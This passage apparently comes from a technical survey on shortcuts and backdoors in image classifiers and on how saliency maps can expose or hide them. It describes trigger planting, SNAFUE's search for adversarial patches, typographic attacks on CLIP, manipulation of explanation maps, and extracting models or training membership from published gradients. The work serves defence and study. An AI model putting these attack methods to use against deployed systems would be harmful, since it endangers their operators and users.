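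An attacker who learns of the shortcut can put grass behind another object to push the label towards "cow", as a trigger would, or photograph a cow on a beach, which may hide it from the classifier. Neither attack requires access to the training data.

Reese and colleagues found that the line between a flawed model and an attacked one is blurred, because attackers could exploit natural trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted, just as they exploit planted triggers. TrojAI's test teams looked for candidate weaknesses in ordinary networks, probed them with patch attacks and made a first attempt to characterize them. In the contests, a warning caused by a natural trojan counted as a false alarm, but it could be useful to a buyer, since an attacker could use the weakness whether or not anyone planted it.

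### Why shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* why such models are difficult to recognize. A backdoor trigger has to override everything else in the image, because the attacker puts it on photos of other classes and changes their labels. A shortcut appears alongside genuine features of its own class, so the network can label most of those photos correctly without the shortcut and usually gives it less weight than a trigger.

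They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels. For the shortcut, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane photos and left the labels alone. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of all photos and changed those labels to "airplane". They then tried to find the patched photos with spectral signatures, a backdoor defence that takes all training images with the same label and finds the direction $v$ in which the network's activations vary most. An image with activations $a_i$ receives the score

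$$\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average for the label. If the average is (2, 2) and $v$ is (1, 0), an image with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.25 and one with (5, 2) scores 9.

The defence separated the backdoored photos perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its AUC for the shortcut was barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos per class, so about half of the photos labelled "airplane" in the backdoored set were patched photos, mostly of things other than airplanes. A group that large and that different from the rest is easy to separate. The network trained with the shortcut may also have made little use of the patch, which would leave little to find in its activations.

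### Grouping heat maps to find a shortcut

An analyst can look for shortcuts by inspecting one heat map after another, but a large dataset has far too many. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps into groups so that the analyst needs to look at only a few from each:

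1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are and divide them into clusters.
4. Check whether the clusters are clearly separate, and look at example images from the unusual ones.

They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starting from the class score. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance

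$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 from two inputs passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Each neuron passes back all of its relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.

The clustering step starts from a table $A$ of similarities between maps. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each map's total similarity to the others, it computes the eigenvalues of

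$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}.$$

The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups. Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4, and the only link between the pairs is a similarity of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups. In practice, these might be photos that the classifier recognized by the animal and photos that it recognized by something else.

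### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos with 20 classes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The convolutional network had a much higher mean average precision overall (72% against 60%), but the two were nearly equal on horses (82% and 80%).

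The convolutional network's heat maps were bright over the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's were often bright in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag, a line of text with copyright information. Nobody had noticed the tag in almost a decade of research with this dataset.

To check whether the tag determined the label, the researchers edited it out of a horse photo, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag had virtually no effect on the convolutional network. The test is a small version of SentiNet's paste test, and it gives much stronger evidence than the heat map because it measures how the output changes when the tag is removed or added.

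Spectral relevance analysis sorted the horse photos into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other parts of a riding ground in another. It relied on the tag in the last two groups, one of upright photos and one of wide photos.

The convolutional network also had a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The analysis showed unusually well-separated groups for aeroplanes, and in one of them the network relied on the borders of the image. Because the network accepts only square inputs, the software had filled out wide photos by repeating the pixels at their edges, which usually produces plain blue around an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

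A shortcut can also cause the classifier to miss an object. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The convolutional network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline.

### Shortcuts in ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for someone to study the eigenvalues of each. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks the classes by how clearly their heat maps fall into separate clusters. The score is the ratio of the distance between clusters to the spread inside them. For example, the one-dimensional clusters (1, 2, 3) and (9, 10, 11) have centres 4 units from the overall mean. The squared distances of the centres add up to 32, the squared distances inside the clusters add up to 4, and the ratio is 8. If the second cluster is (3, 4, 5) instead, the ratio is 0.5. The method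 repeats the calculation for several numbers of clusters and averages the results.

They first tried it on MNIST. For each digit, they coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a separate network. The score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. When the researchers coloured every test image, five of those six networks fell below 30% accuracy, so those five had learned the colour. The network for 8 also mistook many coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero.

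On ImageNet, the researchers ranked the classes using a VGG16 network and then looked for shortcuts by eye in the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A very high score was a good sign of a shortcut. Among the lowest-ranked and random classes, the score was almost useless, and a few of the lowest-ranked classes did have shortcuts. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as a shortcut, so these results are less exact than tests with a planted trigger.

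The suspicious clusters included:

- garbage trucks with the same watermark in a corner of the photo;
- cartons with Chinese characters printed across the middle of the image;
- stoles displayed on mannequins, where the heat map highlighted the mannequin's head;
- laptops, many of them the same computer rendered from the same angle on a white background;
- swimming trunks, where the network relied on men's bare chests.

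The swimming trunks example shows why a person needs to make the final decision. The two clusters that stood out most contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third contained the shortcut. The shortcut was also clearest when the researchers clustered relevance in an intermediate layer of the network rather than in the pixels. Simple features such as watermarks and borders stood out best when they clustered pixel relevance.

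To test whether the shortcuts mattered, Anders and colleagues added each one to every validation photo from 100 classes. The interlocking outlines of jigsaw puzzles made accuracy collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark and a small watermark from the corner of the carton photos had little effect. A heat map can therefore highlight a feature that would be of little use to an attacker. The test can also overstate a shortcut's importance, because a large pattern lowers accuracy partly by covering the object. SentiNet's control, which puts an inert pattern in the same place, could separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of covering the object.

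They also tried to remove the shortcuts. One repair adds the feature to photos of all classes and continues training, so that it no longer helps to predict any of them. With the jigsaw pattern on every photo, accuracy recovered to about 50%. The other repair needs no retraining. It represents the feature as a direction $v$ of length 1 in the activations of a layer, and replaces each image's value along that direction with the average value for images without the feature, $z$:

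$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{T}(a - z).$$

If $v$ is (1, 0) and $z$ is (1, 3), the activations (5, 2) become (1, 2). The repair also erases anything else the network represents along $v$, so it works properly only if $v$ represents only the shortcut.

### Searching for natural images that act as patches

Spectral relevance analysis can find only shortcuts that occur in the images it is given, but an attacker can also combine things that rarely appear together. In a copy-and-paste attack, the attacker cuts a piece out of one natural photo and pastes it into another to cause a chosen error. Before 2023, researchers had found a handful of such attacks on ImageNet classifiers by interpreting the network's features and trying out pieces by hand.

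SNAFUE, one of the tools in the 2023 survey on planted triggers, automates the search. Casper and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-18, with no trigger in it, as follows:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the chosen error, using the generator-based method behind robust feature-level adversaries.
2. Run these patches and about 265,000 natural images through the network, and record the activations in the layer before the class scores.
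3. Pick the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into photos of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to the synthetic patches that worked best, and to the features they share. If feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ among the synthetic patches, its weight is

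$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right).$$

A feature with the values 2, 2 and 2 across three patches has a weight of 1, and one with the values 1, 2 and 3 has a weight of 0.5. A feature with the values 0, 0 and 6 drops out. Only one patch has it, so it is probably not what makes the patches work.

The similarity search reduces the testing for each attack from about 13 million runs of the network to 15,000, because only 300 of the natural images, rather than all of them, have to be pasted into the 50 photos.

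Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce the nine copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet that they knew of, three from each of three earlier studies. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine attacks without human help. Most of the patches resembled the features that people had found, and some were new.

They then searched more widely. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they attacked the five classes the network most often confused with it, and kept ten patches per attack. For unrelated classes, they tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten kinds of traffic object, because a vehicle failing to notice a pedestrian is a realistic danger. A patch covered about 15% of the image and counted as successful if it worked at least half the time.

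| Patches | Classes | Number tested | Successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, all | Similar | 50,000 | 6.9 |
| SNAFUE, best of each ten | Similar | 5,000 | 19.3 |
| Control, cut from photos of the target class | Similar | – | 10.4 |
| SNAFUE, all | Unrelated | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The 6.9% corresponds to 3,451 patches and the 0.1% to a single one. The results look better under a lower standard, which requires only that at least one patch per pair fooled the network on at least one photo. All but one of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes met it, as did 87 of the 100 unrelated pairs. That may be enough for an attacker who can choose both the photo and the patch.

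For the control, Casper and colleagues cut pieces from the centre of photos of the target class and selected the best in the same proportion. These worked better than SNAFUE's patches, so pasting in part of a printer is the better way to get a photocopier labelled as a printer. But that attack reveals little about the network, because a picture containing part of a printer arguably deserves the label. SNAFUE tries to exclude such pieces, so its remaining patches are more surprising. A patch showing a cat can make the network label a photocopier as a printer or an envelope as a carton, and one showing a young child can make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute the last two errors to biases in the training photos. In another case, the network seemed to treat black-and-white birds like killer whales.

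The control does not show how well natural images would work without the similarity search. When a network already confuses two classes, covering 15% of the photo may be enough to change the label, whatever the patch shows. Testing random natural images, with the same exclusion and the same selection of the best, would show how much of the 6.9% comes from the search.

SNAFUE can also miss a weakness. Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers from their planted-trigger study to the natural images and ran the search on the backdoored network. Only two triggers appeared among the ten final patches. In other cases, the patches were too similar to the target class, such as African elephants in an attack on the class "Indian elephant", or shared so many features that nobody could tell which one mattered. The researchers also had one program caption the patches and ChatGPT summarize the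 captions. The summaries correctly mentioned cats and children but usually missed details such as colour.

### Written words as patches

Text can serve as a patch too. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual neurons in CLIP and found some that responded to the same idea in photos, drawings and writing. This suggested that a written word might stand in for the object it names. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

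This typographic attack requires only a pen and paper. CLIP learned from pictures and their accompanying text, and the writing in a picture often describes what the picture shows, so reading that writing is a useful shortcut during training. Unlike the tag on the horse photos, this shortcut cannot be removed by cleaning up a few hundred images. Removing it completely would also stop CLIP from reading signs.

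### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

In all these cases, the analysts had images that contained the shortcut, or a way to search for images that might. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and three co-authors tested the harder case in which the analyst does not know about the shortcut. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer does not know this.

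The team trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs. They added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To measure how much a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and calculated the percentage that it now placed in the shortcut's class. This percentage is the same as an attack success rate. They called a network faulty if the rate was above 85%, so an attacker could easily have exploited every faulty network in the study. They called a network normal if the rate was below 10% for all classes and all three shortcuts.

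They then made three comparisons:

| What the comparison tests | Explanation | Compared with | Meaning of high similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Faulty network, image with the shortcut | A map of the shortcut alone | The method marks the shortcut |
| Unknown shortcut | Faulty network, ordinary image | Normal network, ordinary image | The user gets no warning |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the shortcut | Faulty network, image with the shortcut | The normal network looks faulty |

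The tests covered four saliency methods, including the input gradient and integrated gradients, plus concept activation vectors and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew what to look for, the saliency methods and concept vectors could detect the tag and the stripes but were worse at detecting the blur. On ordinary images, no method reliably distinguished faulty networks from normal ones. Saliency maps also produced false alarms, because a conspicuous tag could appear bright on the map of a network that didn't use it.

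In the second part of the study, 200 people rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, as in the 2020 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Concept scores helped people detect a faulty network only if they had been warned and the shortcut was visible. The other explanations didn't help either group.

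These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had the dataset, and a fifth of its horse photos showed the tag. The engineer in the 2022 test sees only images without the shortcut, like a buyer who inspects a backdoored network without a triggered image. Spectral relevance analysis would help her if she could get the training data, but probably not otherwise.

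### Do the maps contain information that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the numerical part of this result. They use artificial heat maps to show that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In the known-shortcut comparison, an ideal map, which always marked the shortcut when it should, scored 1.000, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. In the unknown-shortcut comparison, where a low score is good, the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that the maps contain no useful information.

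Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced an explanation, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on heat-map explanations.

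| Shortcut | All images (%) | Shortcut's class, shortcut absent (%) | Other classes, shortcut absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9 | 83.7 | 59.0 |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1 | 90.1 | 68.9 |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The third column matters most to a defender. A faulty network's map was usually recognizable even when the image did not contain the shortcut, provided the image belonged to the class that the shortcut predicts. NeuronInspect relies on a similar effect when it looks for traces of a trigger in maps of clean images. Overall, influential training images were more informative than heat maps, with an accuracy of 80% to 89%.

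Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts in a form that people cannot see. This is consistent with the result of the study with 200 participants, and may explain it. The shortcuts that the paper claims to detect as "unknown" would be unknown to a user, but the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut. A defender who could train those networks would already know what to look for. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and then testing it on noise would be closer to a buyer's problem.

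## What are the risks of relying on saliency maps for security?

A defender who accepts a network because its saliency maps look normal assumes that a backdoor would appear as a bright spot and that nobody has tampered with the maps. Either assumption can be wrong. Publishing the maps is also risky because they reveal information about the model and its training data.

### Triggers without a location

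Blended patterns, warps and changes of style affect the whole image, so there is no compact region for a defence to cut out. Image-synthesis tools did little to help people recognize styles.

Suppose a trigger raises the target class's logit by 10 in a 224 × 224-pixel photo. If integrated gradients uses the clean photo as its baseline, the attributions add up to 10. A 32 × 32 patch concentrates them on 1,024 pixels, about 0.01 each. A blended trigger might spread them over all 50,176 pixels, about 0.0002 each, which is 49 times fainter. A defender rarely has the clean photo, so this faint signal would also be mixed with the attributions of the scene itself.

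In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) measured how well such triggers work compared with patches. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks, mostly by taking a network pretrained on ImageNet and retraining only its last layers on poisoned data. Besides BadNets patches, they tested WaNet, which warps the image, and SSBA, which hides a string of text in each photo as an invisible perturbation that differs from photo to photo.

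With 2% of the training images poisoned, the highest attack success rate was 99% for patches, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. On CIFAR-10, a rate near 10% may mean that the backdoor doesn't work, because the formula Abad and colleagues used doesn't exclude images that belong to the target class.

An attacker who can poison only a few images therefore has a reason to prefer a patch, which a saliency map can highlight. This is less reassuring for someone who buys a finished network, because a dishonest vendor can poison as many training images as necessary. The vendor can also train the whole network from scratch, which Abad and colleagues found makes backdoors easier to plant.

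They drew Grad-CAM maps only for a patch trigger, a black square 8% as wide as the image. In GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the highlighted area moved to the square, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. In AlexNet, where the backdoor worked poorly, the highlighting covered the whole image. So a map can be diffuse even when the trigger is a small square.

Abad and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, on the most successful version of each attack on CIFAR-10.

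| Network | BadNets (patch) | WaNet (warp) | SSBA (hidden text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Backdoor and target found | Missed | Backdoor found, several targets named |
| GoogLeNet | Backdoor found, wrong target | Missed | Missed |
| ResNet | Backdoor and target found | Backdoor found, target not identified | Backdoor found, several targets named |
| VGG | Missed | Backdoor found, target not identified | Backdoor found, several targets named |

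Neural Cleanse flagged eight of the twelve networks but identified the target class correctly in only two, both of which had a patch as the trigger. Where it identified the wrong class, it might have flagged the network even without a backdoor. The experiment included no clean networks with which to check this.

Fine-pruning, a repair that doesn't require locating the trigger, worked better. It deletes some of a network's neurons and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Against WaNet and SSBA, the retraining alone greatly reduced attack success. Against the patch, deleting 90% of the neurons almost eliminated the backdoor. These backdoors were planted by retraining a few layers, which may have made them easier to remove than backdoors built in from the start. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains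 after a repair.

A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect therefore needs more than one kind of test. Guo and colleagues likewise write that each backdoor defence targets a particular class of attacks and usually works well only under particular assumptions about the attacker.

### Averaging several maps

Researchers have repeatedly found that an attacker can make a saliency map misleading without changing the classifier's label. Some of the defences below work on any finished network, but others can be used only by someone who controls the network's training.

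The simplest defence is to average several saliency methods. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, scale each map so that its values add up to 1, then average the maps from the input gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. If $\hat E$ is the true explanation, $E_j$ the map from method $j$ and $\bar E$ the average of $J$ maps, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \hat E\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar E - \hat E\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar E\rVert^2 .$$

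The left side is the methods' average error. The last term measures how much the methods disagree, and it is never negative, so the average map's error can't be larger than the left side. For example, if a pixel's true importance is 0.5 and two methods give it 0.3 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, or 0.10 on average. The mean of the two values is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.01.

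The average can still be worse than the best single method. If the two values are 0.5 and 0.9, the first method is exactly right, but the average is 0.7. The formula also assumes that a true explanation exists, and it doesn't show that the average resists an attack.

Rieger and Hansen tested that on 100 ImageNet photos with a VGG16 network. The attacker knew the network's weights and which methods the defender averaged, but could change only the photo. In one test, the attacker tried to make the map resemble a different photo's map. In another, the attacker tried to remove the importance from a square in the centre of the map.

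| Map | Increase in correlation with the attacker's chosen map | Importance left in the centre (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.74 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 2 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 4 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 14 |

The average did best on both tests, but an increase of 0.54 is still large, and the attacker removed 86% of the importance from the centre. Averaging makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. It takes little extra work, since the defender only needs one map from each method and doesn't have to change the network. Rieger and Hansen left Grad-CAM out of the attack tests, so the results don't show how much averaging would help a detector like SentiNet.

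The defence also assumes that the attacker can't change the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen note that manipulation through the weights has transferred to all the saliency methods tested. Averaging can therefore help a company that trusts its own network but not the incoming photos, though it offers much less to a buyer who distrusts the vendor.

### Training a network to have stable maps

A network whose gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical images will also have unstable gradient maps. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, limit this change through the Hessian, the matrix of the logit's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the logit curves. If the Hessian's size is at most $H^*$ everywhere, and a path of length $L$ connects an image $x$ to an altered version $x'$, the gradient maps $h$ satisfy

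$$\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le H^* L .$$

With $H^* = 4$ and an alteration of length 0.1, for example, the map can change by at most 0.4.

The ReLU is a problem for stable maps because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace it with a smoother function, softplus:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right).$$

Between $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, the slope of the ReLU rises from 0 to 1, while that of softplus with $\beta = 10$ rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. Training also uses weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and a direct penalty on the size of the Hessian. Calculating the Hessian penalty exactly would take one backward pass for each input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photo, so training uses an estimate from random vectors, each of which needs only two passes.

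Researchers measured how random noise affects saliency maps by adding it to the CIFAR-10 test images and computing the correlation between the maps for the original images and the noisy ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values.

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
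| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large, but random noise is a weaker test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. The mathematical bound covers such an attacker if the defender knows a value of $H^*$ small enough to be useful.

A stable map isn't necessarily correct either. A method that returned the same picture for every photo would have a correlation of 1. Guided backpropagation, the second most stable method in the ordinary network, may be stable partly because it copies the photo's outlines, which it does even when a network's weights are random.

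Training for stable maps can also reduce accuracy. Strong weight decay lowered it drastically, while a very smooth activation function or a heavy penalty on the Hessian lowered it less. Moderate settings lowered it only slightly, and the best networks reached 88%. Moderate weight decay even helped, since no network trained without it exceeded 86.5%.

The main practical limit is having to train the network this way from the start. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes the exact Hessian penalty as usually infeasible and applies it only to three tabular datasets. Its own training method, R2ET, is designed to keep feature rankings stable.

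### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a result by more than a stated amount. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives one for saliency maps made with a variant of SmoothGrad. The variant makes many noisy copies of an image and, in each copy, assigns 1 to the most important pixels and 0 to the rest. A pixel's value in the final map is the share of copies in which it received a 1.

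The certificate concerns the $K$ highest-ranked pixels. If $h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest value in the averaged map, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ whenever

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_{[2K-i]},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $K$ is 100, the 70th largest value is 0.90 and $\rho$ is a fifth of $\sigma$. The left side is then about 0.81. If the 130th largest value is no higher than that, at least 70 of the top 100 pixels will stay there, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

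This calculation assumes infinitely many noisy copies, so with a finite number the defender has to allow for sampling error. SmoothGrad normally uses 50 copies, but for an ImageNet photo that would require a gap of at least 0.79 between the two values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore use 8,192 copies, which reduces the sampling error from 0.395 to 0.031 but takes about 160 times as much computation per photo. The guarantee then holds with 95% probability.

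The certificate also covers only very small changes. The ImageNet certificates that Levine and colleagues plot in detail use a $\rho$ of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so an attacker could change at most 58 of a photo's 150,528 values by one level each without exceeding the limit. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate appears loose for larger changes. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the maps resisted stronger attacks better than ordinary SmoothGrad did, and about as well as a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients.

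Levine and colleagues also tested whether training a network to resist adversarial examples makes its saliency maps harder to manipulate. They attacked the maps of two MNIST networks and measured what share of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there. The share was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. The adversarially trained network had high-quality maps, as Tsipras and colleagues had predicted, but these were almost as easy to manipulate as the other network's. Training aimed at protecting the maps raised the share above 80%, though this protection is not guaranteed.

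Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the guarantee to individual pixels and to any saliency method. Their procedure also draws a map for many noisy copies of the photo and marks the top $K$ per cent of the pixels in each map. A pixel that is in the top group in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies is certified as important, and one that is outside it in more than that share is certified as unimportant. The procedure gives no verdict on the others. The verdicts hold for any change to the photo shorter than

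$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

For example, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. The guarantee then covers an attacker who changes about 665 colour values of an ImageNet-sized photo by one level of brightness each, which is still very little. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the network less accurate on the noisy copies. A higher $\tau$ also extends it but leaves more pixels without a verdict.

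The certified map is more useful to a security analyst because it shows which parts of the image are reliable, while Levine and colleagues' certificate gives only one number for the whole image. Even if 90 of the 100 most important pixels are certain to stay in the top group, the ten that might drop out could be the ones over a small trigger.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. They measured the share of pixels that were certified, whether the certified pixels fell on the right photo in a grid of several, and how far the network's confidence dropped when they removed the pixels certified as important. LRP and RISE had the best balance across these three measures. RISE covers random parts of the photo and combines the results, so it needs many runs of the network to draw one map. The certificate needs a new map for every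 noisy copy, which multiplies the number of runs.

Neither certificate covers large visible changes. A 32 × 32 sticker that shifts every colour value beneath it by 0.5 makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 28, hundreds of times the limits above. The certificates also don't cover tampering with the weights. If a network has been manipulated, certification shows only that its map is stable.

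### Checks that do not take the map on trust

The most direct way to check a saliency map is to cover the region it marks, and to cover other regions of the same size as a control. Suppose the network labels a sign "speed limit" with a probability of 0.98. If covering the marked region lowers the probability to 0.20, and covering other regions lowers it only to 0.95 on average, the marked region clearly matters. If the probability stays near 0.95 in both cases, either the map is wrong or the network has enough evidence elsewhere, perhaps from a trigger that covers the whole image.

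Dombrowski and colleagues describe a more detailed version called pixel flipping, which replaces pixels one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the class score should fall much faster than it would with a random order. As with occlusion, though, the score may fall only because the altered image looks unlike the training data. Some researchers therefore retrain the network on images with the marked pixels removed. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new network instead of the suspect one, so it is of little use for finding a backdoor.

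Defenders can also compare saliency maps from several methods. In Rieger and Hansen's tests, images altered to fool guided backpropagation had much less effect on LRP, so strong disagreement between methods can be a warning. But saliency methods often disagree on untouched photos too, as they did in Lin and colleagues' trigger tests, so the defender first has to measure how much they disagree on clean images. Occlusion is useful here because it doesn't rely on gradients. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, especially if the attacker could have changed the weights.

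For that reason, it matters where the network and its training data came from. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's origin, filtering inputs while the model is in use, and continuously monitoring for unusual behaviour. They consider no single safeguard sufficient.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file is altered. If the developer publishes the hash of the original weights, a customer can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and check that the two match. Hashes of the training images would similarly reveal whether pictures on an expired web domain had been replaced, as long as someone recorded the hashes before the replacement. But a matching hash only shows that the file is the one the developer released, not that the developer was honest or that the original data was clean.

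### What published explanations reveal

Some companies may want to show customers a saliency map with each decision. For a linear classifier, a complete gradient map would reveal the whole model except its constant offset, because the gradient is the list of weights. If the classifier had 150,528 inputs, someone could get all its weights from one query that returned the gradient, but would need more than 150,000 queries if they saw only its scores.

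In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) show that a similar problem affects neural networks. They prove that an algorithm can learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer from its gradients, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on the input dimension. In their experiments, reconstructing a model from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstructing it from predictions.

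The first loss is commercial, since a competitor gets a copy of the model. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on similar networks, so an attacker can also use the copy to prepare them without sending suspicious queries to the original.

A company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries and publishing less detail in its explanations. A coarse Grad-CAM map, or a statement that the decision depended on the upper left of the photo, contains far less information than the gradient of every colour value. Even the ordinary map of Simonyan and colleagues leaves out the gradient's signs and two of the three colour values at each pixel. These measures make reconstruction harder, but the proof for complete gradients doesn't show how much detail is safe to publish.

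Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the training data are chest X-rays from patients with one disease, learning that a person's X-ray was included could disclose their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations help attackers work out which examples a network was trained on. Networks often classify their training examples with higher confidence, and gradients tend to be small when confidence is very high. An attacker can therefore use the spread of the values in a gradient map to guess whether the image was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations based on backpropagation can leak a significant amount of information about individual training examples.

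Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, leaked less information about the training data in tests, but their explanations were somewhat worse. A developer can also train the network with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the trained network. This protects against membership inference more generally, but it usually lowers accuracy.

Both kinds of leakage depend on outsiders seeing the explanations. A security team that inspects a network internally can use the most detailed maps available, as long as it doesn't publish them.

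### NIST's guidance on inspecting models

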